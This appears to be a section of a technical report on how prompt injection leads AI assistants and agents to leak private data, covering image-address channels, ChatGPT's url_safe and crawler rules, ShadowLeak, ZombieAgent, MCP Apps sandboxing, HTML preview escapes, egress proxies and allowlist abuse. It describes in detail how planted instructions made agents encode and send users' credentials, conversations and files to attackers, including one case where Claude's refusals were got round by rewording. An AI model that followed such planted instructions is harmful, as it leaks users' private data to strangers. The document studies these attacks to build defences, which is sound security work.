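The formula gives an upper limit on what the choice and order of addresses can leak, and real leaks are smaller because models make mistakes. It leaves out other signals, such as the delay between requests. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals on four web agents. In each trial, the researchers used a test page to infer which of four topics the agent was researching. They identified the topic correctly 93.8% of the time from the link the agent chose out of four, 67.9% from the order of its requests, and 58.6% from their timing. The choice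 of address was the most reliable of the three signals, so it is the most important to limit.

### Four ways to lower the capacity

The host application can limit the number of requests, send them in a fixed order, refuse to request the same address twice, or fetch everything in advance. These rules have very different effects with the 64 prepared addresses from the example.

| Rule | Most that the requests can convey | Equivalent in characters of the key |
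|---|---|---|
| No restriction, 40 requests | 240 bits | 40 |
| At most 5 requests | 30 bits | 5 |
| 40 requests, sorted alphabetically | About 96 bits | 16 |
| 40 requests, no address twice | About 217 bits | 36 |
| Sorted, and no address twice | 64 bits | 10 |
| All 64 addresses fetched in advance | 0 bits | 0 |

**A cap on requests** is easy to add, and Rehberger suggested one to OpenAI in 2023. The cap has to apply across multiple answers, because an attacker limited to five images per answer still gets the whole key after eight answers.

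With **a fixed order**, the host application waits until the answer is complete, then requests the images alphabetically. The log still shows how often the model used each letter, but not in what order.

**Caching** means keeping a copy of each picture and showing the copy when the picture comes up again. It has the same effect as a rule against requesting an address twice, as long as the attacker can't switch it off. GitHub's *About anonymized image URLs* explains that a picture's owner can send a header that stops Camo from reusing an old copy. This is useful for a picture that changes, but in an attack, the attacker owns the picture and can use the header to turn caching off.

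An attacker who can add addresses to the list can defeat both sorting and caching by preparing a separate address for each character in each position, such as one for "a in first place" and another for "a in second place". For the 40-character key, that takes 64 × 40 = 2,560 addresses. The model uses each address at most once, and the order of requests no longer matters because each address encodes its character's position. All 240 bits still leak in 40 requests.

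**Fetching everything in advance** is the only one of the four that reduces the capacity to zero. The host application requests every picture in a document when it imports the document, whatever the user later asks, so the attacker's log is the same whether the discount is 15% or 50%. The model can then choose any of the stored copies, since showing one sends nothing to the attacker. But if the application fetches only the pictures that the model picks, the choice leaks again.

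Fixing every permitted address in advance is practical for pictures in a folder of contracts. It is harder for an agent that researches a question on the open web, because nobody knows beforehand which pages it will need. Liang and colleagues showed how much such an agent gives away, then tested a compromise. Their attacking website offers the agent links to several topics, records which one it follows, and then offers narrower topics. It never instructs the agent to reveal anything. After an average of 6.5 rounds per question, the researchers could reconstruct the concepts in the user's question with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true concepts found, and a perfect score is 1. Four existing defences, which filter content or check that the agent keeps to its task, lowered the score by at most 0.03.

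The paper's defence fetches every link on a page and lets the agent choose among the copies. When the agent needs something else, the defence mixes that request with randomly chosen ones. This cut the score to 0.39 but raised the number of page fetches per question from 6.5 to 27.9. The attacker still found 91% of the true concepts, but they were hidden among many false ones. That gives real protection to somebody's research interests, but it would protect a password less well, because an attacker can try several candidates and see which one works.

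### OpenAI's url_safe check (2023)

GitHub could turn off images because Copilot Chat is useful without them. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep showing images from the web, so in December 2023 it began checking each image's address separately. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the mechanism, called url_safe. Before the chat page loads an image, it sends the address to OpenAI's server, which reports whether the address is safe.

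Rehberger immediately tried one address for each letter and digit, and nine of the 36 passed the check. It accepted the address ending in `a.png` and rejected the one ending in `d.png`, for no reason he could see.

Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* later worked out part of the rule, which let an address through if it already appeared in the text the user supplied. This stopped the model from adding a password to an address, but an attacker could still plant one address for each character. The check also accepted any fragment of the user's text, including the beginning of an address. A single long address containing the whole alphabet was therefore enough, because the model could send any letter by cutting the address off after it.

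Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes another way to prepare addresses. The check always accepted `bing.com`, and Bing gives every page in its search results a fixed `bing.com` address that redirects to the page. These addresses stop working if altered. Tenable got Bing to index one page for each letter, collected the 26 addresses, and had ChatGPT display them in the order that spelled the private text.

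### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent (2025)

The url_safe check applied to what ChatGPT displayed. Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for a report, opens web pages from OpenAI's servers. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the researchers saw no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open.

In their attack, the victim had connected Deep Research to Gmail and asked for a report on the day's email. One message contained hidden instructions to look up an employee's name and home address, encode them, and open a URL containing the result. The agent did so without displaying anything. The victim's browser was not involved, so neither its policy nor the employer's network monitor could have stopped this.

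Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Radware says its final method worked every time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints what appears to be the same email and reports that it worked 50% of the time. Radware used several versions of the email, which may explain the difference.

After the repair, ChatGPT would open an address only in the exact form it had received. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule that Radware reported on 26 September. The attacker's email now contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit and one for a space, 37 in all. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening these addresses one after another, unchanged. Each request conveyed at most log₂ 37 bits, or about 5.2.

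Radware also prepared a separate version of each address for each position, to keep the characters in order. With ten positions, the letters and digits require 36 × 10 = 360 addresses. In another version of the attack, a file that the victim shared with ChatGPT added an instruction to ChatGPT's long-term memory to read the attacker's email before every answer. A limit on requests per answer would only have slowed that attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025.

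Anthropic's assistant Claude had a similar weakness. Its web page reader could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already read. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul built a website whose pages linked to further pages, one for each possible next letter. The site contained instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Because the site could create new links at every step, he didn't have to prepare a list of addresses, and the order of the letters was always clear. In response, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on the pages it reads.

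### OpenAI's public-web rule (2026)

Exact matching had failed against ZombieAgent and in Paul's test because the attacker supplied the addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes a system in which the approved addresses come from OpenAI's own crawler, a program that finds public web pages much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if the crawler has already seen that exact address.

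If there is no match, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. By March 2026, the check also covered pages opened by Deep Research or in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

OpenAI says it didn't rely on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect to an untrusted one, and a short list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Its new rule permits only addresses that a crawler has already seen, which also avoids the problem of shared domains. A Google Form may be public, but the crawler would not have seen the address that submits a particular victim's emails to it.

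The rule stops ShadowLeak, because a URL containing an employee's home address would not be in the index. It also stops ZombieAgent as Radware built it, provided that the 37 URLs appear only in an email.

### Does the rule stop attacks that choose among prepared addresses?

An attacker can first publish a website with 36 ordinary pages, one for each letter and digit, whose addresses contain no private data. Once the crawler has visited these pages, ChatGPT can open each one without a warning, and the sequence of visits spells out the secret.

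In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger points out that the owner of a larger blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, and that OpenAI acknowledges this method in its technical paper on the rule. He did not test the method against the current ChatGPT, but Tenable's attack through Bing had the same structure and worked.

By the formula, each visit to one of 36 pages conveys about 5.2 bits, so the 40-character key would take 47 visits. If the attacker gets 4,096 pages indexed, 20 visits are enough. The data is conveyed by the choice of page at each visit, not by the addresses themselves. OpenAI argues that a public address is unlikely to contain a user's private data, which is correct for every address here. OpenAI words its guarantee narrowly enough to allow for this kind of leak, since the rule is meant to prevent quiet leaks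 "through the URL itself".

Even so, the rule makes the attack harder. The attacker has to build the pages and wait for a crawler that may never visit them, while ZombieAgent needed only an email. OpenAI can also check its own records for a run of visits to dozens of pages on one obscure site. The warning for unknown addresses helps less against this method, because it shows the user one address at a time. A user who would refuse to open an address containing a password may see no harm in one that ends in a single letter.

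Rehberger suggests caching each page for a few minutes and not letting the agent visit the same address twice in a session. Either measure would hamper an attacker with 36 pages, who needs to reuse letters, but would do little against one with 4,096, since a random key split into pairs of characters rarely contains the same pair twice.

OpenAI could close the gap by opening its stored copy of a page instead of the live page. The crawler requested the page earlier, at a time unrelated to any user, so this amounts to fetching everything in advance. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode works this way. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that web browsing in this mode uses only cached content, and that no live requests leave OpenAI's controlled network. The protection depends on how OpenAI fills the cache. If the crawler fetched a missing page when the agent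 asked for it, the attacker would see the agent's choices again.

With Lockdown Mode on, search results may be out of date or missing, ChatGPT may not show images in its answers, and Deep Research and agent mode don't work, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. The mode doesn't change network access in Codex, and OpenAI warns that data can still leak through connected apps.

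## Who sets the policy when an answer contains a running app?

Some assistants can answer with a small working program as well as text. If the purchasing manager in the invented firm asks for a comparison of three suppliers, the assistant might produce a page with a slider that changes the order quantity and recalculates the prices. The model writes the page in HTML and JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run, and the host application displays it in or beside the conversation.

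Loading an image sends only the data that the model wrote into its address. An app's JavaScript can read what the user types, encode it, spread it over a hundred requests and wait an hour before sending the first. If it ran directly in the chat page, it could also use the user's login to open other conversations. The host application therefore needs separate mechanisms to limit what the app can reach inside the browser and which servers it can contact.

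### The frame and its permissions

A frame is a web page displayed inside another page. Browsers keep pages from different origins apart, so a script in a frame at `apps.example` can't read the chat page around it at `chat.example`. The two pages can still send each other messages if they have code to receive them.

The host application can restrict the frame further with HTML's `sandbox` attribute. If the attribute is empty, the page in the frame can't run scripts, submit forms, open windows or download files. The host's developers can then grant individual permissions by name, such as `allow-scripts`. One permission lets the frame open popups that keep its restrictions, and another removes those restrictions from the popups.

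The sandbox doesn't limit ordinary network requests, so a frame that is allowed to run scripts can send data to any server unless a Content Security Policy forbids it. The host can send the policy as a header with the frame's page, or put it in a `meta` tag at the top of the app's HTML.

Willison, in *12 posts tagged “content-security-policy”*, reports that browsers kept enforcing the policy even when later JavaScript tried to change the tag. He tested this in 2026 while building his own version of Claude Artifacts. The result matters because the app's own code runs in the same page as the tag and might try to remove it. Some developers still prefer to send the policy as a header. In January 2026, ochafik (2026), in *fix*, changed an example host application to do this and described the method as tamper-proof.

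### Claude Artifacts

Anthropic's Claude can build small web apps called Artifacts. As Willison described them in June 2025, they run in a sandboxed frame, and CSP headers restrict their access to outside servers. Anthropic writes those headers, so if a poisoned document leads Claude to write a hostile app, the app still runs under Anthropic's policy.

The policy rules out some features that users want. In 2024 Willison saw someone complain that they couldn't build an Artifact that analysed images, although Claude could analyse them. The app would have had to send each image to a model over the network, and the policy blocked that request.

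Anthropic later gave Artifacts a function that sends a prompt to Claude and returns the reply. Developers no longer had to connect their apps to a model themselves, and usage counted against the account of whoever ran the app. Willison calls the function a hole in the sandbox. The risk of data theft is fairly low, because the prompt goes to Claude and the app's author has no server log to read. But a host that adds such functions has to check each one separately, because the frame's CSP covers only the requests that the frame makes.

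### How a tool server asks for domains

An assistant's maker can write one strict policy for apps that its own model produces. This is harder when another company supplies the app, because a map has to load map images and a booking form has to reach a booking service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data, has an extension for such apps called MCP Apps. Maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed it with the creators of an earlier project, MCP-UI, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The specification reached a stable version in January 2026.

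A tool server is a program that offers tools to assistants through MCP. Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, set out how it supplies an app:

1. The server describes its tools to the host application. A tool's description can name an interface, at an address that starts with `ui://`.
2. The host fetches the interface's HTML from the server, together with a list of the domains it needs.
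3. The host builds a CSP from the list and displays the HTML in a sandboxed frame.
4. The host sends the app the tool's input and result as messages.

The list belongs in a field called `_meta.ui.csp`, which has four parts. Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp* gives their meanings and defaults.

| Field | What the app wants to do | CSP directives | If the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
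| `connectDomains` | Open connections from its scripts | `connect-src` | No outside connections |
| `resourceDomains` | Load images, scripts, styles, fonts and media | `img-src`, `script-src`, `style-src`, `font-src`, `media-src` | No outside files |
| `frameDomains` | Display other pages inside itself | `frame-src` | No inner frames |
| `baseUriDomains` | Change the base address for its relative links | `base-uri` | Its own origin only |

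If the server declares nothing, the host must apply a default policy that blocks every connection the app's scripts try to open. The app may load scripts, styles, images and media only from its own origin, and may load nothing else. The policy also includes `'unsafe-inline'`, which permits scripts and styles written directly into the page, and `data:`, which lets the page include a picture as text. Neither requires a request to an outside server. Allowing inline scripts would be a serious weakness on an ordinary website, but here the whole page is somebody else's code and wouldn't work without its scripts.

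These defaults are strict, but they don't include `form-action`, so they don't restrict where the app can submit forms. The sandbox has to block form submission instead, and it does so only if the host doesn't grant permission for forms.

The field names could also mislead a reviewer into thinking that data leaves only through `connectDomains` and that `resourceDomains` just lists places to fetch pictures from. An image request can carry data in its query just as well. Because `resourceDomains` covers several kinds of file, an app that needs photographs from a host also gets permission to run scripts from it.

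CORS is a second rule, which an API server uses to tell browsers which websites' scripts may read its replies. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* explains that an app may need both CSP and CORS. CORS doesn't prevent exfiltration, because the attacker runs the receiving server and can set its rule to allow every website.

### The host's duties

The host must build the policy from the domains the server declares and block all others. It may make the policy stricter but must not add undeclared domains. If the host is a web page, it must also put a second frame, on a different origin from its own, between itself and the app. This outer frame applies the policy and passes messages in both directions.

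The host should, but does not have to, log each policy for later review and warn users when an app requires outside domains. It may also keep a general allowlist or blocklist for all apps. A host can therefore follow every mandatory rule and still accept whatever domains a server requests, without telling anyone.

### OpenAI's Apps SDK

OpenAI's Apps SDK, a kit for building apps that run inside ChatGPT, also uses MCP. It came before MCP Apps and influenced its design. In the Apps SDK, the domain list goes in the `openai/widgetCSP` field. A toolkit from Nuxt, a framework for building websites, copies a developer's list into both that field and `_meta.ui.csp`, so that ChatGPT and other hosts apply the same rules.

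Other differences are small. The Apps SDK has two settings for whether the model and the app may call a tool, and MCP Apps merges them into one list. Each host also chooses the domain for an app's frame, and Salomon and colleagues give examples under `claudemcpcontent.com` and `oaiusercontent.com`. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, ChatGPT now supports MCP Apps, as do Claude, VS Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A weakness in how the standard handles declarations could therefore affect many products.

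### What a declaration proves

Suppose the small firm adds a delivery-tracking tool whose server declares `maps.example` and `stats.example`. The host can restrict the app to those two domains, but the declaration lists only domain names, so the host can't tell from it who runs `stats.example`, who else can read its logs or why a delivery map needs it. A hostile server can declare the domain it uses to collect stolen data.

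It may not even need to, because MCP Apps gives the app several ways to act through the host, and the declared list doesn't govern them.

| What the app does | Who makes the request | What the specification asks of the host |
|---|---|---|
| Loads a file or opens a connection | The browser, from the app's frame | It must block undeclared domains |
| Asks to open a link (`ui/open-link`) | The browser, in a new tab or window | It may refuse |
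| Offers a file from a web address for download (`ui/download-file`) | The host can fetch it | It should ask the user first, and may refuse |
| Calls a tool (`tools/call`) | The host, which contacts the tool server | It may block the call or ask the user first |

If the host fetches a file from a URL that contains private data, it sends that data to the server at that URL. A tool call is simpler still, because the app can put the data in the call's arguments, which go directly to the tool server. That server can then pass the data to anyone, and no policy in the user's browser applies there.

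The risk depends on what data the app can access. The server already has the tool's input and result, but it doesn't have what the user types into the app, and a convincing form could get the user to enter a password. The app can also send a message into the conversation as if the user had written it, or add text for the model to read later. A hostile app could use this to request the firm's contracts and have the model pass their contents to one of the server's tools. The specification lets the host ask the user for consent before accepting such a message but doesn't require it.

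The policy is more useful when the server is trustworthy but its app has a bug. If the delivery tool displays customers' comments without cleaning them, a script in one comment might run inside the app. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that Akamai, an internet security company, warned of cross-site scripting and deceptive content in MCP Apps. A short domain list would make it hard for the script's author to receive data directly, because the author doesn't control the tool server or its declared domains.

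A server can also change its declaration after somebody has reviewed it. The domain list may appear in the server's list of resources, which the host can inspect when it connects, and again with the HTML, when the host fetches the app. If the two differ, the host must use the one sent with the HTML. Salomon and colleagues allow this so that apps can vary from one response to the next, but a hostile server could show a reviewer an empty list and ask for `stats.example` later. A careful host would save the approved list and refuse any additions, which the specification permits because a host may always be stricter.

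The specification also suggests that hosts identify approved HTML by its hash, a short code computed from the exact text, so any change to the HTML produces a different hash. However, a script that the app loads from its `resourceDomains` can change without affecting the hash.

### Asking the user about each domain

In a 2026 experiment, Willison let the user decide which servers to add to the allowlist. An app runs in a sandboxed frame under a strict CSP. When its code tries to contact a server that isn't on the list, a modified version of the browser's request function catches the error and reports it to the page outside the frame. That page shows the user a prompt to add the server to `connect-src`. If the user agrees, the page adds it and reloads the app.

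In Willison's example, the app requested access to `api.inaturalist.org`, a service with records of wildlife sightings. Most people could judge that request from an app that displays such records. The request also comes at a useful moment, just after the user has asked the app to do something. The allowlist grows only when the app needs another domain.

The same question is much harder to answer for `docs.google.com`. Superhuman's own developers permitted that host, apparently without realising that Google Forms would accept data sent to it as an image request, and a user can't tell this from the name. An attacker who writes the app can also choose a reassuring domain and time the request to coincide with something the user wants. Agreeing once permits every later request to that server, whatever it contains. The experiment showed that a browser can support such prompts, but it didn't test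 how well people answer them.

An administrator has more time and knows which data the company considers private. Salesforce already makes administrators approve the outside addresses that its agents use. For the delivery tool, an administrator could ask the supplier what `stats.example` is for, or allow the maps and block the statistics. Many people use assistants without an administrator, so the assistant's maker has to do this work for them. It can examine an app once for all its users and reject shared domains and known relays.

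Several parties can share the decision. The host can permit a domain only if the server has declared it and either an administrator or the maker's own reviewers have approved it. It can then prompt the user only in the few remaining cases, where the user may know something the reviewers don't. The declaration works well as an upper limit, because an honest developer who lists two domains gives everyone a reason to block a third.

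### Two ways out of ChatGPT's HTML preview

ChatGPT can turn a block of HTML in a conversation into a small working page, called an HTML preview. In autumn 2026, the security companies Check Point and Parameter published separate ways around its restrictions. A stricter domain list for the preview wouldn't have stopped either one, because CSP doesn't control which page a new window opens or what messages a frame sends to the surrounding page.

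Check Point's attack used popups. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT intercepted the preview's direct attempts to open a window, but the sandbox permissions still allowed popups and let them escape the sandbox. The researchers created another frame inside the preview and used that frame's own, unmodified popup function to open windows free of the preview's restrictions.

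An attacker could plant the page through a crafted prompt, a customised version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. The page could then send out the conversation even in Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's optional setting against this kind of theft. In the desktop app, the attack was zero-click. The popup could also display a fake ChatGPT update to trick the user into downloading malware.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, before Check Point's findings appeared on 5 November. The most reliable fix for such a flaw is to remove the popup permissions, because the browser applies the sandbox to every frame inside the preview, while code that replaces a function protects only the frame in which it runs.

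Parameter's attack exploited a weakness in ChatGPT's main page and left the preview's sandbox intact. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes a shared conversation that contained a preview and an ordinary graph. To draw the graph, ChatGPT loaded a mathematics library into its main page. The library accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard from any frame without checking the sender, and these messages could contain HTML. The preview sent one that made the main page create a new frame, which had no sandbox restrictions and which the browser treated as part of `chatgpt.com`.

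ChatGPT's CSP still blocked scripts written directly into that frame, but it permitted scripts from YouTube. One YouTube address returned a script that included text from the request, so the researchers could make it return their own commands. Those commands ran with the victim's login. They listed the victim's conversations, opened a private one and sent part of it to the researchers' server, and they could have taken any other action in the account. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, notes that the commands sent the data in an image request.

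At first the victim had to open the shared link and click the preview button once, but in a later version opening the link was enough. Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October 2026, and by 26 October OpenAI's web pages were rejecting the messages. OpenAI gave the flaw its highest severity rating and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison thought was rather low. Parameter tested the attack between separate accounts and reported no use of it by criminals.

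The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) calls the YouTube step a workaround, not the cause. Without YouTube on the allowlist, the preview could still have inserted HTML into the main page, where an attacker could have shown a false message or a login form. But the YouTube entry allowed the attacker's code to run, which is the same weakness that Weichselbaum and colleagues found in most script allowlists in 2016.

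## Does a domain allowlist work for an agent's own network access?

A browser enforces a Content Security Policy only on the pages it displays. An agent that runs programs in a sandbox, or opens web pages through a tool, sends requests that don't pass through the user's browser, so the policy doesn't apply to them. The agent's developer has to build an equivalent check.

Suppose the small firm replaces its chat assistant with an agent that can write and run programs. The poisoned price list can now cause the agent to run a program that sends the supplier contracts to the stranger's server, without using an image. An image address holds about 1,500 bytes, but a program can put whole files in the body of a POST request. It can also log in to a service with an API key or use a non-web connection.

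An agent's allowlist is also harder to write in advance than a chat page's. A chat page needs pictures from a few hosts and is still useful if some are missing. A coding agent has to download software packages, read documentation and copy code from other projects, and its user may not know which sites a task needs until the agent fails to reach one.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a reason not to rely on the model to prevent data theft. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a filter that looks for planted text would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic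 concludes that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have helped.

### How an egress proxy works

An egress proxy is a program outside an agent's sandbox that all the agent's network requests must pass through. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (2026), the engineer simedw describes two incomplete designs and then the one now in use.

The simplest design puts the proxy's address in environment variables. Common tools follow these settings, but a program can ignore them and connect straight to an outside server with a few lines of code. Placing the agent on an internal network with no route to the internet works better, but the agent may still be able to look up host names, contact other services on the host computer, or use IPv6, a newer form of network address that rules written for IPv4 don't cover.

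The final design adds a firewall that allows connections only to the proxy's address and port. It drops all other traffic, including name lookups and the packets that tools such as `ping` send, because a program can hide data in either. The environment variables remain, but only to help ordinary tools find the proxy.

Removing name lookups from the sandbox closes the DNS leak that browsers could not be relied on to stop. Programs give the host name to the proxy, which looks it up. The proxy then has to check the resulting IP address, because a permitted name can point to a machine inside the company's network. A well-known target is `169.254.169.254`, where programs on Amazon's cloud servers can obtain temporary credentials. simedw's proxy rejects any address that isn't public, then connects to the same address it checked. If it looked the name up again, the domain's owner could supply a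 harmless address for the check and a different one for the connection.

To open an encrypted connection, a program requests a tunnel through the proxy to a named host and port, and the proxy checks the host name against the allowlist. In this system, each run of the agent carries a short-lived token that identifies the customer and the run's permissions, so two runs can have different allowlists.

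Redirects need no special rule when the program follows them itself. If a permitted site redirects the program to another host, the program has to request a new tunnel, and the proxy checks the new hostname against the list. A proxy that can read paths can also check them after a redirect. CSP ignores paths after a redirect for privacy, but that reason doesn't apply here because the agent's operator writes the list. If the proxy follows redirects on the program's behalf, it has to check each new address against the list, or an open redirect on a permitted host can send it to any host.

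### Whether to inspect encrypted traffic

Once the tunnel is open, the proxy passes along encrypted data, so it can't read the path, the query, the method or the file inside. It has only the host name, and it relies on the program to give the right one. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns of domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted host when it connects and then names a different site inside the encrypted request. This can work when both sites use the same content delivery network.

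A proxy can prevent this by decrypting the traffic. It presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the real server. This lets it apply rules to the whole request, such as allowing the agent to read public code but not write to private projects.

Inspection also lets the proxy keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox. The agent receives a placeholder, and the proxy puts the real key into each outgoing request. Planted text can't make the agent reveal a key it has never had, though it can still make the agent send out the contracts.

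The main difficulty is maintenance. Every program in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and different programming languages look for certificates in different places, so simedw sets five variables. If one is missing, a program fails, and the agent may respond by turning certificate checks off. Some programs accept only one specific certificate and may not work through the proxy at all. The proxy also handles every document and password in readable form, which makes it a valuable target.

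### Defaults in three coding agents

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent (formerly the coding agent) can all limit network access by domain. The table compares Claude Code's sandbox on the user's computer with the other two agents' cloud services. Its sources are Anthropic's and GitHub's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent internet access*.

| | Claude Code sandbox | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent |
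|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Sandbox off; once it is on, the list starts empty | No internet while the agent works | Firewall on, with a recommended list |
| Preset lists | None | Empty, "Common dependencies", or all domains | Package repositories, container registries, certificate authorities and browser downloads |
| Limit on request methods | No documented setting | Optional limit to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS | No documented setting |
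| Narrowest entry | A host and port | A domain | A folder on a host |
| Not covered | Web and file tools, MCP servers, hooks | Setup scripts | MCP servers, setup steps |

Codex cloud has the strictest default. Its setup scripts run with full internet access to download what the project needs, and the internet is turned off before the agent starts work. As with fetching every picture in a document in advance, the downloads finish before the agent reads any planted text, so the text can't influence them. On a user's own computer, OpenAI also leaves the network off for Codex's commands by default. Users who turn it on can add a proxy whose rules cover every program a command starts.

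The "Common dependencies" option allows 71 domains. They include `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `azure.com` and `google.com`, where anyone can open an account. If the `google.com` entry also covers subdomains, it permits the Apps Script and Google Forms addresses that got past the image policies of Bard and Superhuman.

The limit on request methods helps block uploads. In OpenAI's example, a planted bug report makes Codex send the latest commit message, a developer's note on a code change, to an outside server by POST. With only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS allowed, Codex couldn't send that request, but it could still put the message in the URL of a GET request.

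When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it allows the destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex gets web pages only from OpenAI's cache, as in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

### Exceptions in Claude Code and Copilot

Claude Code first relied on permission prompts, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of them. Anthropic then built a sandbox, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. A user who turns it on still has to decide about each new host, unless the `strictAllowlist` setting refuses unlisted hosts without asking.

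In auto mode, Claude instead names the hosts that each command needs, and a separate classifier model reviews them along with the command. This saves the user from prompts, but it isn't an allowlist in the usual sense because the models propose and approve hosts during the task. Planted text that misleads both models can add a host. The strict setting turns off this way of adding hosts too.

The allowlist doesn't protect commands that run outside the sandbox. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing, and if a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside. Administrators can disable both behaviours.

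GitHub permits more hosts by default but turns its firewall on for everyone. An allowlist entry can name a domain, which also covers its subdomains, or a folder on one host. Since April 2026, organisation owners can set the rules for all their organisation's projects, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). They can also stop project administrators from adding entries, which is allowed by default.

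When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This helps reviewers notice an attack. But the address may contain the stolen data, as in CSP violation reports, and anyone can read the pull request on a public project. A safer warning would leave out the query and most of the path.

GitHub says that its firewall is not a comprehensive solution and that sophisticated attacks may get around it. Anthropic was more confident when it introduced its sandbox, saying in *Beyond permission prompts* that the sandbox ensured that even a successful prompt injection was "fully isolated". Anthropic's current documentation says the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete boundary. This is more accurate because the web tool and MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so an agent whose shell commands can reach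 only one host may still be able to open any page through another tool.

A company can close that gap by running the agent and all its tools inside one container or virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and sending all traffic from it through the proxy. Tools that run on another company's servers would still make their requests from those servers.

### A permitted host with an attacker's account

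Even a well-built proxy can let data reach a stranger's account on a permitted host, because a host name does not identify an account. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against the sandbox where Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers. SecurityWeek reports that the sandbox had network access by default on certain plans.

The default list, "package managers only", was short. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how its first entry, `api.anthropic.com`, caught Rehberger's attention. Every customer of Anthropic's API uses that host. The API can store uploaded files, and the API key in a request determines whose account they go to.

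Rehberger wrote a document containing hidden instructions and an API key for his own account. When a user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation as a file and used the key to upload it to Rehberger's account, where he could open it. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB, as much as 20,000 image addresses of 1,500 bytes each. Claude often refused, apparently because the visible API key looked suspicious, but Rehberger found a version it accepted.

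Rehberger reported the attack on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme. On 30 October it told him that such flaws were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake. Rehberger had already argued that this was a security flaw in the default network settings. The cause supports his view, because the allowlist would have permitted uploads to anyone's account even if a better-behaved model had refused more often.

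Anthropic had not fixed the problem when it released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026. PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days later. In its test, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file that posed as a guide to analysing them but contained instructions in tiny white type. Cowork followed the instructions and uploaded the largest document it could find to the researchers' account without asking for approval. The document included financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

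PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In another test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork's domain allowlist was meant to protect users from this kind of theft.

Anthropic later said that it had treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now considers each entry a "capability grant" because the agent can use every function the host offers. When Anthropic allowed its own API, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

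The same reasoning applies to other hosts that coding agents commonly need. If the list contains `github.com`, an attacker can plant text that gives the agent a login token for the attacker's own project and tells it to copy private code there. A package registry accepts uploads from anyone with an account, so an attacker could have the agent publish the firm's contracts as a package. Embrace The Red suspected that other entries on Claude's short allowlist would allow similar attacks.

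### Tying requests to the user's own account

Rehberger suggested fixing this by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic did much the same for Cowork. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes on only requests that carry the token issued to that machine, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key.

It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch another address. Without that rule, an attacker might have left the account alone and used the API as a relay.

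Anthropic explains that it couldn't make this check on its servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other program that uses the API. The origin of a request is visible only inside the virtual machine. But the proxy runs in the same virtual machine as the agent's programs, so an attacker who took full control of that machine might be able to bypass it. The attacker would still have to get past a proxy that ran outside the machine.

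The proxy can also supply the credential itself. In simedw's system, it overwrites the login header of each request to a model provider with the real key. If planted text makes the agent put an attacker's key in that header, the proxy replaces that key, and the upload goes to the customer's own account.

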